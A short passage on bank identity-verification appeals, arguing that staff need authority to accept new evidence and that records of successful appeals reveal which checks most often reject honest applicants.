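Appealing to an employee will achieve little if the employee only compares the same two photos again. The applicant needs to be able to add evidence, and the employee needs the authority to accept it.

Appeals also give the bank information about false rejections that it otherwise lacks. If it records the documents, phones and filters involved in each successful appeal, it can find the checks that most often reject honest people. It will still undercount false rejections, because many of the people affected will give up or go to another bank.
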